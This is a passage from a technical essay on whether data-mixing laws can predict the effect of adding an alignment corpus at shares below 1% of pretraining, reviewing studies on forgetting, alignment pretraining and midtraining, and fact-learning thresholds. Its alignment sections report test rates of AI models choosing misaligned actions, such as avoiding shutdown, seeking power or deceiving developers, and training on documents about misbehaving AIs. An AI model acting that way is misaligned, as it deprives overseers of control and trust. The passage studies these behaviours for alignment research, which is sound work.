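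The researchers also tested small shares in other parts of the study. For a corpus of 10 million tokens of mathematics, they used 26 evenly spaced shares up to 7.8%, about three of them below 1%. In a sweep with two scarce sources, Wikipedia and scientific papers, the lowest combined share was 2%. When they divided this in proportion to the sizes of the two sources, Wikipedia received a sixth, or 0.33%.

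These runs could provide a lot of information about the slope near zero, but the reported scores mostly measure how well the law predicts later training at shares it was already fitted to. For a fixed model size, Sedova and colleagues fitted their law to the first half of training and tested it on the second half of the same runs. When they fitted the law to smaller models and used it to find the best share for a larger one, the predictions for French and Swahili fell outside the range of shares they had tested. They attributed this to the narrower range of shares at that model size.

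### Random mixtures rarely land near zero

Random sampling avoids the fixed minimum of a grid but seldom produces a very small share. If every point of the simplex is equally likely and there are m sources, the probability that a given source has a share below x is

1 − (1 − x)^(m−1).

For seven sources, this gives 5.9% for a share below 1% and 0.6% for a share below 0.1%. The median share is about 11%.

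| Sweep | Expected runs below 1% | Expected runs below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 sources, 40 runs | 2.3 | 0.24 |
| 7 sources, 200 runs | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| 17 sources, 64 runs | 9.5 | 1.0 |

In a sweep of 40 runs over seven sources, there is a 79% chance that no run has the small source below 0.1%, and a 9% chance that none has it below 1%. The few runs below 1% are spread almost evenly across that range on a linear scale, so nine in ten of them are above 0.1%. Getting ten runs below 0.1% would take about 1,700 runs on average.

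More sources make small shares more common, because the average share falls. The last row of the table matches the size of the RegMix sweep and assumes uniform sampling, though RegMix may have drawn its mixtures differently. Most of the information in a sweep like this is still about shares of several percent. The additive law in Dai and Zheng's comparison has 35 constants for each source whose loss it predicts, fitted to fewer than 64 mixtures. A handful of runs near zero has little influence on constants that must also fit all the other mixtures.

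When a sweep has few low-share runs, the prediction near zero depends mainly on the formula's shape, so the error can go in either direction. If the true curve is steep near zero, a formula that levels off too early will underestimate the effect of the first tokens, as the exponential did in the constructed example. If a source has almost no effect below some threshold share, a smooth formula will overestimate its effect there.

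### Fitting methods that favour large shares

Two low-share runs in a sweep of 40 would have limited influence on the fit even if every run counted equally, and some fitting methods reduce that influence further. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* minimises the Huber loss, in which errors above 0.001 count roughly in proportion to their size rather than their square. This prevents a few bad runs from spoiling the fit, but it also reduces the influence of a few good runs that the formula can't explain.

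Suppose one set of constants gives a formula that mispredicts the loss of two low-share runs by 0.1 each and fits the other 38 runs perfectly. A second set fits the two low-share runs perfectly but mispredicts each of the other 38 by 0.01. Switching from the first set to the second lowers the sum of squared errors from 0.02 to 0.0038 but raises the total Huber loss from 0.00020 to 0.00036. A least-squares fit would therefore use the second set, and a Huber fit would use the first. The Huber fit is the better choice if the two runs are faulty, but if they are the only evidence of a steep curve near zero, it discards the information the developer needs.

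Sedova and colleagues deliberately give more weight to runs with large shares and many repetitions. The weight of each run is the larger of 0.01 and r·h, the product of share and repetitions. A run with a 0.1% share has the minimum weight of 0.01 unless it repeats the corpus more than ten times. A run with a 20% share and 15 repetitions has a weight of 3, so it counts as much as 300 runs at the minimum. This weighting suits their goal of predicting when a model begins to overfit a scarce corpus, but it is a poor choice for predicting what happens at a 0.1% share.

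They checked that their law still beat its rivals under other weights, including equal weights, but they changed the weights only when scoring the predictions. The check therefore doesn't show how the constants would change if they refitted the law with equal weights, or how accurate the law is for the runs below 1%. Under equal weights, the law's R² on the German data was 0.90, though much of the variation in that data may come from large rises in loss caused by overfitting.

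Dai and Zheng used squared errors for their own models, which gives large misses more influence. But some formulas diverge at a share of zero, and for those they may have left zero-share runs out of the test as well as the fit. If so, the 1.5% error of their best formula comes from an easier set of measurements than the errors of formulas that can handle a share of zero.

When low-share runs get too little weight, the high-share runs largely determine the shape of the fitted curve. As in the constructed example, an exponential will then usually underestimate a steep early drop, while a plain power law can overestimate it. Predicting the direction of the error requires already knowing roughly what the true curve looks like.

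### What the small source displaces

In the two-source sweep of Ye and colleagues, raising code from 25% to 75% meant cutting web text from 75% to 25%. The change in the loss on code therefore combines the effects of adding code and removing web text, and no statistical method can separate the two using that sweep alone. The fitted coefficient is still useful for predicting other mixtures of code and web text, but it may be wrong for a run in which code replaces books.

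With more than two sources, one share no longer determines the others. In a uniform random sweep over m sources, the correlation between any two shares is −1/(m − 1), or about −0.17 for seven sources. This weaker correlation makes the effects of different sources easier to separate, but each coefficient is still meaningful only relative to the text that the source replaces.

How much it matters which data the alignment corpus replaces depends on the outcome being predicted. Take a linear law for the loss on alignment text, with a slope of −10 for the alignment corpus, −0.3 for academic papers and 0 for web text. Replacing web text with 0.1% of alignment text lowers the loss by 0.0100, and replacing academic papers lowers it by 0.0097. The difference is negligible because a token of the alignment corpus lowers this loss far more than a token of either other source. Now suppose the outcome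 is the loss on textbooks, and the alignment corpus has a slope of only −0.2 while the other two slopes stay the same. Replacing web text then lowers the loss slightly, but replacing academic papers raises it slightly. A prediction based on a sweep that always replaced web text would therefore have the wrong sign for a run that replaced papers.

Differences between runs in the other sources can be a bigger problem than displacement. In a random sweep, a run with 0.1% alignment text and one with 0.5% may also have very different amounts of academic papers. With the slopes above, the extra 0.4 percentage points of alignment text lower the loss by 0.04. If the 0.1% run also has 10 percentage points more academic papers, those papers lower its loss by 0.03. The runs then differ in loss by only 0.01, and a direct comparison gives a slope of −2.5 instead of the true −10. If the 0.1% run has 10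 percentage points fewer papers, the comparison gives −17.5.

A law that includes academic papers can correct for this if it estimates their effect accurately. The formula of Ge and colleagues can't, because it uses only the share of the source whose loss it predicts. In their sweep, mathematics problems made up 0.07% of one fitted mixture and 4.3% of another. Between the same two mixtures, code from GitHub rose from 3.5% to 10.2% and one collection of books fell from 7.6% to 2.8%. If code also helps a model predict mathematics problems, the formula attributes some of code's effect to the mathematics share and overestimates that share's importance. If the books also help, their decline causes an error in the opposite direction, and the net direction is unknown.

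When we know which sources are useful, we can predict the direction of the bias. The law underestimates the small source's benefit if related text is more common in the low-share runs, because that text hides some of the harm of having little of the small source, and overestimates it if related text is less common there. With only two or three runs below 1%, such an imbalance can easily arise by chance.

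### The number of documents also varies

The share a researcher sets for a run can differ from the share the model receives. Sedova and colleagues draw each training example independently, taking it from the small source with probability h. In a run of n examples, the number from the small source averages nh, with a standard deviation of √(nh(1 − h)). When h is small, this is approximately √(nh).

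A run of 100 million tokens contains about 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. At a share of 0.1%, it should contain 100 documents from the small source, give or take 10, so the actual share will often be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.11%. At 0.01%, it should contain 10 documents, give or take about 3, so the share could easily be a third higher or lower than intended.

| Tokens in the run | Expected documents at 0.1% | Standard deviation | Relative variation |
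|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 3 billion | 3,000 | 55 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

Errors in the number of documents a run receives matter mainly for very short runs. A 10% error changes a proportional effect by about 10%, which is much less than the error from choosing the wrong formula. These errors also tend to average out because some runs receive too many documents and others too few, so they don't systematically change the slope if the effect is proportional to the share.

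When each extra document lowers the loss by less than the one before, drawing 10 too few raises the loss by more than drawing 10 too many lowers it. The average loss at an intended share is therefore slightly higher than the loss at exactly that share. The difference is usually tiny for 100 expected documents, but it grows as the expected number falls. The loss also depends on which documents are drawn, because 100 documents may include several unusually useful ones or none, but this variation doesn't consistently raise or lower the loss.

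### Why a small average error can hide a large mistake

Mean relative error, the usual measure of a mixing law's accuracy, is the size of the prediction error divided by the actual loss, averaged over test runs. At a loss of 2.5, even a low value such as 0.5% means an error of 0.0125, which can be larger than the entire effect of a source that makes up less than 1% of the mixture.

Suppose the loss on alignment text is 2.50 when a model has seen none of the corpus and 2.49 when the corpus makes up 0.1% of its training data. A formula that predicts 2.50 in both cases misses the whole effect, but its error in the second case is only 0.4%, which is very accurate by the standards of published mixing laws.

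Relative error looks small partly because it divides by the total loss, most of which no change of mixture can remove. If the loss is 2.5 and only 0.3 of it is reducible, an error of 0.0125 is 0.5% of the total but about 4% of the part that the mixture can affect. Dividing by the loss also gives more weight to sources whose loss is small, which can reverse a ranking, as it did for the exponential law and BiMix in Dai and Zheng's comparison.

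Averaging also hides large errors. Suppose a law predicts the loss on each of seven sources in 40 test runs, which makes 280 predictions. Its predictions for the small source are off by 0.1 in the two runs where that source's share is below 1%. At a loss of 2.5, those are errors of 4%, large enough to make the law useless for choosing a small share, but they add only 0.03 percentage points to the average over all 280 predictions. Laws with average errors of 0.50% and 0.53% would look equally good in a published table.

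Results for individual sources show how much an average can conceal. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, the additive law had an average error of 1.39% when it predicted the losses of a 3-billion-parameter model from smaller ones. By source, the errors were:

| Source | Error on the smaller models used in the fit | Error on the 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (filtered web text) | 0.29% | 0.31% |
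| Stack Exchange | 0.51% | 0.36% |
| Common Crawl (web text) | 0.29% | 0.58% |
| Books | 0.29% | 0.80% |
| GitHub | 0.65% | 1.17% |
| arXiv papers | 0.50% | 2.09% |
| Wikipedia | 0.92% | 4.45% |

At a loss of 2.5, the error would be about 0.008 for C4 and 0.11 for Wikipedia. The more flexible joint law reduced the error for Wikipedia to 2.09% but raised the error for GitHub from 1.17% to 2.51%. A developer adding an alignment corpus cannot know in advance whether its error will be closer to that of C4 or Wikipedia.

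These figures combine two kinds of error, because the test changed both the model size and the mixture. The law may be right about the effect of Wikipedia's share but wrong about how the loss on Wikipedia falls as models grow. It would then predict the loss poorly but might still rank mixtures well.

A developer deciding whether to add 0.1% of alignment text needs the difference between the predicted losses with and without it. If a law overestimates both losses by 0.1, the errors cancel and the predicted benefit is exactly right. If a second law overestimates one loss by 0.005 and underestimates the other by the same amount, it will predict a true benefit of 0.01 as either 0.02 or zero. The second law would still have a much lower mean relative error than the first.

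It also doesn't show whether a prediction is too high or too low, so developers can't use most published errors to decide which way to adjust. Ye and colleagues, however, noted that their predictions for a 1-billion-parameter model were lower than the actual losses, and they attributed this to the steps that extrapolate to longer training and larger models. Such an error could affect every mixture about equally, in which case it would hardly change the predicted benefit of adding a small source.

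## What experiments at very small shares have measured

The largest set of runs below 1% comes from research on forgetting rather than alignment. When a pretrained model trains further on a narrow source such as court opinions, it gets worse at predicting the general text it first learned from. A common remedy is to mix some of that general text back in. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* that this takes very little of it.

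### Old text at 0.1% to 5% of fine-tuning

In one study, researchers pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text and then fine-tuned them separately on each of 12 sources from the Pile. They used five sizes of each source, from 300,000 to 30 million unique tokens, and made the original web text 0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the fine-tuning data. Trying every combination took 1,500 runs. In each run, they measured the loss on web text at the point where the held-out loss on the new source was lowest.

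Their formula for that loss is

L = L₀ + A·D^β/((1 + Bp)N)^α + E,

where L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D the number of unique tokens in the new source, N the number of parameters and p the share of old text. Only the middle term depends on p. The constant E is about 0.05 for every source and remains even if p is 100%. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which fine-tuning raises again after pretraining has lowered it.

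The curve bends at a share of around 1/B, as in the effective-data formulas. At that share, the old text reduces forgetting as much as doubling the number of parameters would. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the fitted constants and give the fraction of the middle term that each share removes.

| New source | B | 1/B | Removed at 0.1% | Removed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
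| Free Law (court opinions) | 263 | 0.38% | 17% | 63% |
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.35% | 13% | 51% |
| PG-19 (books) | 368 | 0.27% | 22% | 71% |
| PubMed Central | 474 | 0.21% | 23% | 70% |
| PubMed abstracts | 523 | 0.19% | 28% | 76% |
| arXiv papers | 544 | 0.18% | 27% | 75% |
| Stack Exchange | 892 | 0.11% | 30% | 72% |
| GitHub | 1,512 | 0.07% | 43% | 82% |
| OpenWebText2 | 1,544 | 0.06% | 26% | 59% |
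| Enron emails | 1,560 | 0.06% | 35% | 73% |
| Europarl (parliamentary proceedings) | 1,849 | 0.05% | 54% | 89% |
| DM Mathematics (exercises) | 9,135 | 0.01% | 82% | 96% |

A sweep that started at 10% would miss most of the drop. According to the fitted curves, between 88% (for Wikipedia) and 99% (for DM Mathematics) of the total drop happens before the share reaches 10%. Three of the 12 sources have a B within 5% of 1,500, the value in the earlier constructed example where an exponential missed almost the whole effect.

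The paper's abstract says that 1% of old text "prevents" forgetting, while its conclusion says only that old text helps mitigate forgetting. Either description can be fair, depending on how much the model would forget without old text. For the smallest model and 30 million tokens of new text, the fitted middle term without any old text is about 1.76 for DM Mathematics and 0.12 for Wikipedia. With 1% old text, both fall to about 0.06, which is a large improvement for DM Mathematics and a modest one for Wikipedia.

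The best loss on the new source also hardly depends on p, and when the new source is very small, a little old text can even lower that loss by delaying overfitting.

### How well the forgetting law is tested

The law's average error is 0.49% of the total loss, which is small compared with an effect of 1.7 but not compared with the effects in the largest model. With 30 million tokens of Wikipedia, the fitted middle term for the 1.27-billion-parameter model is only 0.02, and including 1% old text removes half of it, or about 0.01. The average error for Wikipedia is 0.34%, or about 0.009 at a loss of 2.5, which is nearly as large as that reduction. The estimate of B for Wikipedia must therefore come mainly from the smaller models.

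Bethune and colleagues also fitted the law to models of up to 334 million parameters and at most 3 million tokens of new text, then predicted the results for larger models and more text. The average error rose only to 0.83%, but this test used the same five shares as the fit. The most relevant test for someone extrapolating to a small share would be to fit the law without the runs at 0.1% and then predict them, which the researchers didn't do.

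One alternative curve shape they tested replaces the factor containing B with (1 − p)^κ, which is almost the same as an exponential in p when p is small. Its average error was 0.67%. The difference in error between the two shapes is small, but it suggests that runs at shares between 0.1% and 5% can help distinguish shapes that would be very hard to tell apart from runs above 10%.

The individual values of B are less reliable than the curves. B and α partly compensate for each other, since a larger B makes the curve fall sooner and a smaller α makes it fall more slowly. OpenWebText2 and Europarl have similar values of B, but 1% of old text removes 59% of the middle term for OpenWebText2 (α = 0.32) and 89% for Europarl (α = 0.74). A prediction that uses a B from this table therefore also needs the matching α.

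### Keeping old knowledge is easier than adding new knowledge

In one run that Bethune and colleagues describe, a model fine-tuned with 1% old text reached its best checkpoint after about 1,800 steps, which included roughly 600,000 tokens of old text. At a share of 0.1%, the same number of steps would include only 60,000 tokens, too few for any model to learn general English. The old text works because the model has already learned it, and occasional exposure is enough to stop the parameters drifting away.

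An alignment corpus usually has to teach something the model doesn't know, such as the contents of a constitution or how an AI should act when it could avoid being shut down. There is no reason to expect the same B for such a corpus. The response could be much weaker, or even flat up to some threshold, as in some experiments with synthetic biographies.

The forgetting runs show that a share of 0.1% can strongly affect a model's loss, and that a smooth formula with a finite slope at zero can describe the effect.

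The analogy is closer for a developer who has already put alignment text into pretraining and wants its effects to survive later stages. Mixing the same text into those stages at a share of 0.1% to 1% would be much like what Bethune and colleagues did. But they measured only loss, so their results don't show whether behaviour would be as easy to preserve.

### Documents about AI behaviour at 1%

The alignment pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues are the closest to testing a new alignment corpus. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Documents in which AIs behave well made up about 1% of each stage for one model, and another model was trained on the same amount of text about AIs that behave badly.

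Each of the two corpora contains about 5.5 billion tokens, so a model probably saw each document about once, though the paper doesn't report how many times. The researchers trained a third model on data from which they had filtered most discussion of AI, and a fourth, the baseline, on the ordinary data alone.

The test has 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action. Of these, 2,671 came from articles about AI safety, and for each one the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they can be used to check whether the models learned anything beyond the scenarios in the corpus.

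The aligned documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the article questions, as mentioned earlier, and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, so the effect wasn't limited to situations the documents had covered. The documents about misaligned AIs had a much smaller effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the article questions and leaving it at 40% on the textbook questions. Filtering alone lowered the rate to 31% on the article questions and 22% on the textbook questions.

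All of these models then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The gap narrowed, but when the system prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the baseline model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with aligned documents. The safety examples in the post-training data mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not AIs seeking power or deceiving their developers. Post-training data aimed at those behaviors might have closed more of the gap.

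Any loss of capabilities is hard to estimate. With aligned documents throughout training, the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74%, and the score on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, fell from 66% to 55%. When Tice and colleagues added the same documents to the filtered data, neither score fell, but the score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 35% to 24%. If the documents damaged a particular ability, the score on the same benchmark should fall both times, so much of the variation may be chance.

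### The same documents later in training

Tice and colleagues also trained models that saw synthetic documents only near the end. Some models saw 500 million tokens of these documents spread through midtraining, while others saw the same 500 million tokens after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Either way, the documents made up about 0.09% of all the tokens the model had seen before post-training. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions, and its last column gives the rate with the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt.

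| Synthetic documents | Share of all tokens | Share while they were being added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45% | 34% |
| Aligned, throughout | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned, in midtraining | 0.09% | 1% | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.09% | 50% | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 1% | 1% | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned, in midtraining | 0.09% | 1% | 67% | 42% |
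| Misaligned, after midtraining | 0.09% | 50% | 74% | 43% |

Before post-training, aligned text gave better results at 0.09% of all tokens than at 1%. This is more likely due to timing than to the smaller share, because the model saw the 0.09% last and its effect had less chance to fade. The documents were also far more concentrated in that final stage.

After post-training, adding the documents late no longer works better than adding them throughout training, and without a system prompt the midtraining version does clearly worse (24% misaligned choices against 13%). Surprisingly, the model that saw misaligned documents throughout training ended up better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

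The study includes only one share above zero for documents spread over the whole of training, and two points can't determine a curve. A straight line from a misalignment rate of 45% at zero to 9% at a 1% share gives 41% at 0.1%. A curve that drops quickly and then levels off could pass through the same two points and give 14%. The late-insertion runs don't show which is right, because they changed the timing as well as the amount. Each full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000, which is probably why the study doesn't include more shares.

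Less text might have been enough, since misalignment rates typically reached their final level relatively early in midtraining. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 8.4 billion tokens, and at a 1% share, each interval contained about 84 million tokens of synthetic documents. But midtraining also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, which taught the models the format of the test and may explain some of the early change.

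The content of the documents mattered at least as much as their quantity. Models trained with 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI did much worse on the same questions than models trained with 500 million tokens of scenario documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested documents from the same collection on a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. The researchers trained it on about 340 million tokens of either aligned or misaligned documents, with nothing else mixed in, and then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models still differed in the expected direction, but by less. On most chat tests, models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly. On tests where the model acts as an agent, both averaged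 about the same as a model trained on neither. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may be too few.

These results come from a single dose, so they can't be used to fit a curve. But they suggest that even an accurate curve for the multiple-choice questions could be of little use for predicting how a model behaves as an agent.

### Experiments with several doses

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* provides the most detailed dose curve for alignment text. Its experiment is set in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models train on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, while control models train on unrelated text. All models then learn the task from 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter is also the cheapest. They are tested on cases where the right crew under the charter is not the cheapest.

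| Model | Tokens of charter text | Followed the charter | Control | Followed the charter after 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 million | 18% | 21% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 million | 39% | 29% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19 million | 49% | 18% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 22% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 million | 48% | 40% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 million | 46% | 32% | 6% |
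| Gemma 3 27B | 50 million | 62% | 26% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 43% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 1 billion | 89% | not run | 17% |

For the 12-billion-parameter model, 5 million tokens raise the rate 10 percentage points above the control, 19 million raise it 31 points, and 50 million raise it 43. If the effect were proportional to the dose, the 43-point increase at 50 million tokens would imply increases of about 4 points at 5 million and 16 at 19 million. The first tokens therefore seem to raise the rate more than later ones, as in the steep curves of the forgetting experiments.

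Results at the lowest doses are harder to interpret. Control models were trained without charter text, and their rates range from 18% to 29% for the 12-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 43% for the larger Gemma. Each figure comes from 3,000 test decisions, so sampling error in the test is only about one point. Nearly all of this spread must come from differences in training, and each cell has only one training run. The 10-point gain at 5 million tokens could therefore be noise. The result at 1 million tokens is compatible with a small benefit or none, so it is unclear whether the effect begins gradually or only above a threshold.

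By contrast, the smaller Gemma 3 4B followed the charter in 11% to 12% of cases whether it was trained on 1, 5 or 50 million tokens of the corpus, about the same as its controls. Someone using it as a proxy would have predicted that none of these amounts would affect larger models. Mixing-law sweeps usually use even smaller proxies.

The last column of the table shows how much the curve depends on later training. For this column, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) with cases where the clerk picks the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The rate for the 12-billion-parameter model then stays between 7% and 9% at every dose. The same doses of the same corpus therefore produce a steep curve after one fine-tuning set and an almost flat one after another.

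The researchers varied the length of the midtraining stage and kept charter text at half of it, so this is not strictly a sweep over shares. The charter text is still a tiny share of everything a model has seen. If the base model had trained on 10 trillion tokens, 50 million would be 0.0005% of the total. The result shows that text inserted at the end can work at such a share, but it doesn't show what the same 50 million tokens would do if spread across all of pretraining.

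*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) did vary the share within a stage, while keeping the total number of documents roughly constant. Its synthetic documents were meant to stop a model that learns to cheat on tasks from becoming misaligned more broadly. They made up 50%, 10% or 1% of the fine-tuning mix (about 56,000, 11,000 or 1,500 documents). Misalignment was higher than the baseline at all three shares and rose slightly as the share fell. The response may have already levelled off at 1%, or something other than the content of the documents may have caused the increase. A run at 0.1% and one with ordinary documents alone would help distinguish these explanations.

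The effect of adding more examples can level off even sooner in post-training. *SAFEPATH* (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mix of safety examples and ordinary reasoning examples. Eight safety examples were enough for a large drop in harmful answers, and using up to ten times as many changed little. These examples train a specific response to harmful requests, which a model can probably learn much faster than it can learn a general disposition from documents.

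Several other studies used only small corpora but didn't vary the amount systematically. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2,500 documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of such compassion, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. After further training on 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, the gap had shrunk from 36 points to 6, and after 5,000 it was less than one point. The documents contained 5.1 million tokens and the answers 0.19 million, so the initial gap doesn't show that documents work better per token.

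### No fitted law for a safety corpus below 1%

Nobody appears to have published a mixing law fitted to real training runs in which a safety or alignment corpus made up less than 1% of the tokens. Existing work on scaling laws for alignment varies other things. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size. In one set of text classifiers, for example, the compute needed to push the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as N^0.60, but that exponent doesn't describe the effect of changing a corpus's share.

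*Scaling Laws for Alignment Pretraining*, an anonymous paper, is only an apparent exception, because its results are simulated and no models were trained. It reports that shares from 0.01% to 10% all improve alignment in models of up to 70 billion parameters, and its fitted law has an R² of 0.99996. But it generated these results from a chosen formula with some random noise, then fitted the same formula to them. The near-perfect fit shows only that the fitting procedure partly works, as the fitted coefficient for model size was 42% below the value used to generate the results.

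## Checking for a share below which nothing is learned

The charter experiments left open whether alignment text starts to work with the first tokens or only above some minimum amount. If there is a minimum, a smooth formula fitted at larger shares will predict a benefit at 0.1% that doesn't exist. The strongest evidence for such thresholds comes from *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models memorise facts.

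### Biographies mixed with web text

Gu and colleagues invented large numbers of people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They used templates to turn these details into short biographies, changing the wording and order each time a model saw one. They mixed the biographies with web text and trained models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested each model by asking it to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". Only an exact match counts as correct, and guessing gives an accuracy of 0.44%. Because the details are random, a model can't learn them from the web text.

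The table shows results for 70-million-parameter models trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. Each figure is the average of three runs, and the standard deviation across runs was at most about 3 percentage points.

| Share of biographies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Models with 410 million parameters, trained on data that included 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy on the biographies at shares up to 30% and about 80% accuracy at a share of 40%. The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models showed similar jumps in shorter runs with far fewer biographies.

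More training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter model trained on 512 billion tokens still scored near zero after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. A 410-million-parameter model did no better after about 200 exposures to each.

Gu and colleagues also measured how much training the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach 40% accuracy. They fitted a power law to shares from 30% to 55% and used it to predict the training needed at 25%, five percentage points below the fitted range. Although the curve fitted well, with an R² of 0.985, the true figure was more than 2.9 times the prediction. An exponential fitted to shares of 30% and above was even closer to the data, with an R² of 0.998, but the true figure at 25% was still more than twice its prediction.

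These thresholds are far above 1%, but the source contained 320,000 unrelated biographies, so at a share of 30% each one supplied only about one in a million training tokens. This frequency per biography is more useful than the 30% figure for judging other sources.

### Why limited capacity produces a threshold

The theory of Gu and colleagues treats a trained model as a store with room for M bits of information, filled in whatever way lowers total loss most. Suppose a source with share h of the mixture consists of unrelated facts, each with frequency p within the source. Storing one more bit of these facts lowers the loss on the source by p, so it lowers the loss on the whole mixture by h·p. Because the facts are equally common, each bit lowers the loss by the same amount until the model has stored every fact.

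Web text offers diminishing returns. If a model that spends all its capacity on web text has a loss of C + A·M^−α, the last bit lowers that loss by αA·M^−(α+1). Web text makes up 1 − h of the mixture, so the last bit lowers the total by (1 − h)·αA·M^−(α+1). The model gains by moving that bit to the facts only if

h·p > (1 − h)·αA·M^−(α+1).

The threshold share h* therefore satisfies

h*/(1 − h*) = αA/(p·M^(α+1)).

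When the threshold h* is small, it is proportional to 1/(p·M^(α+1)). Doubling the number of facts halves p and doubles the threshold. Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283, so a model with ten times the capacity has a threshold about 19 times lower. The number of training tokens doesn't appear in the formula, which fits the finding that longer training barely helped.

The theory predicts an abrupt change because all the facts have the same value, so a share large enough to make the first fact worth storing is nearly large enough for the rest. The required share rises only slightly as the model loses web knowledge, because each bit it loses is more valuable than the one before.

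By a rough calculation, the change should be abrupt. In earlier experiments, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, which is 140 million bits for 70 million parameters. The details in 320,000 biographies amount to about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of that. If the model started learning biographies at a share of 27%, it should have learned all of them by about 30%. But accuracy was only 58% at a share of 45%. The theory assumes that the model trains long enough to allocate its capacity optimally, and 32 billion tokens were probably too few.

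### How well the theory holds up

To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, with the most common group appearing 1,000 times as often as the rarest. They mixed the biographies into web text at a 1% share and recorded the frequency at which each model's accuracy fell below 80%. This threshold frequency fell with model size M as M^−1.15, which is close to the predicted M^−1.28 for such a simple theory.

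They found a similar pattern in public models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data. Larger Llama, Qwen and Gemma models reliably answered questions about less popular subjects, though the slope of this relationship between size and popularity differed between model families.

The theory predicts the results of the two main experiments less accurately. The 410-million-parameter model has nearly six times the capacity of the smaller one and had four times as many biographies to learn. Scaling up the smaller model's threshold predicts a threshold of 12% to 18% for the larger model, but the larger model learned almost nothing at 30%. Part of the reason may be that each biography appeared a quarter as often as in the smaller model's training run, which was the same length. The exponent is therefore only a rough guide to how a threshold changes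 with model size.

One surprising prediction is that a model can learn more from a source when developers discard part of it. If they discard half the facts but keep the source's share fixed, each remaining fact appears twice as often, which can lift it above the threshold. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model and a share of 20%. They appear to have counted discarded biographies as failures, so the last column gives the approximate accuracy on the biographies they kept.

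| Biographies kept | Accuracy on all 1.28 million | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 23.5% | 94% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% | 71% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Increasing the number of biographies by 11%, from 720,000 to 800,000, eliminated nearly all of the model's learning. These figures also support the theory's claim that the threshold depends on the number of facts. If the limit at a share of 20% lies between 720,000 and 800,000 biographies, 1.28 million should need a share of 29% to 31%. The actual threshold was between 30% and 40%.

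Subsampling also helped with real Wikipedia biographies. At a share of 10%, keeping only half of them quadrupled the number of birth dates a model learned. Another approach was to add compact versions containing only a name, birth date and occupation, which raises the frequency of each fact without raising the share. When the compact versions had 30% as many tokens as the original text, the model learned twenty times as many facts.

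If the capacity explanation is right, a model that ignores the biographies should have slightly more capacity for web text and so predict it slightly better. But the runs with 640,000 and 800,000 biographies had the same loss on web text, 2.688, although the second had learned almost none of its biographies. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the expected difference is small.

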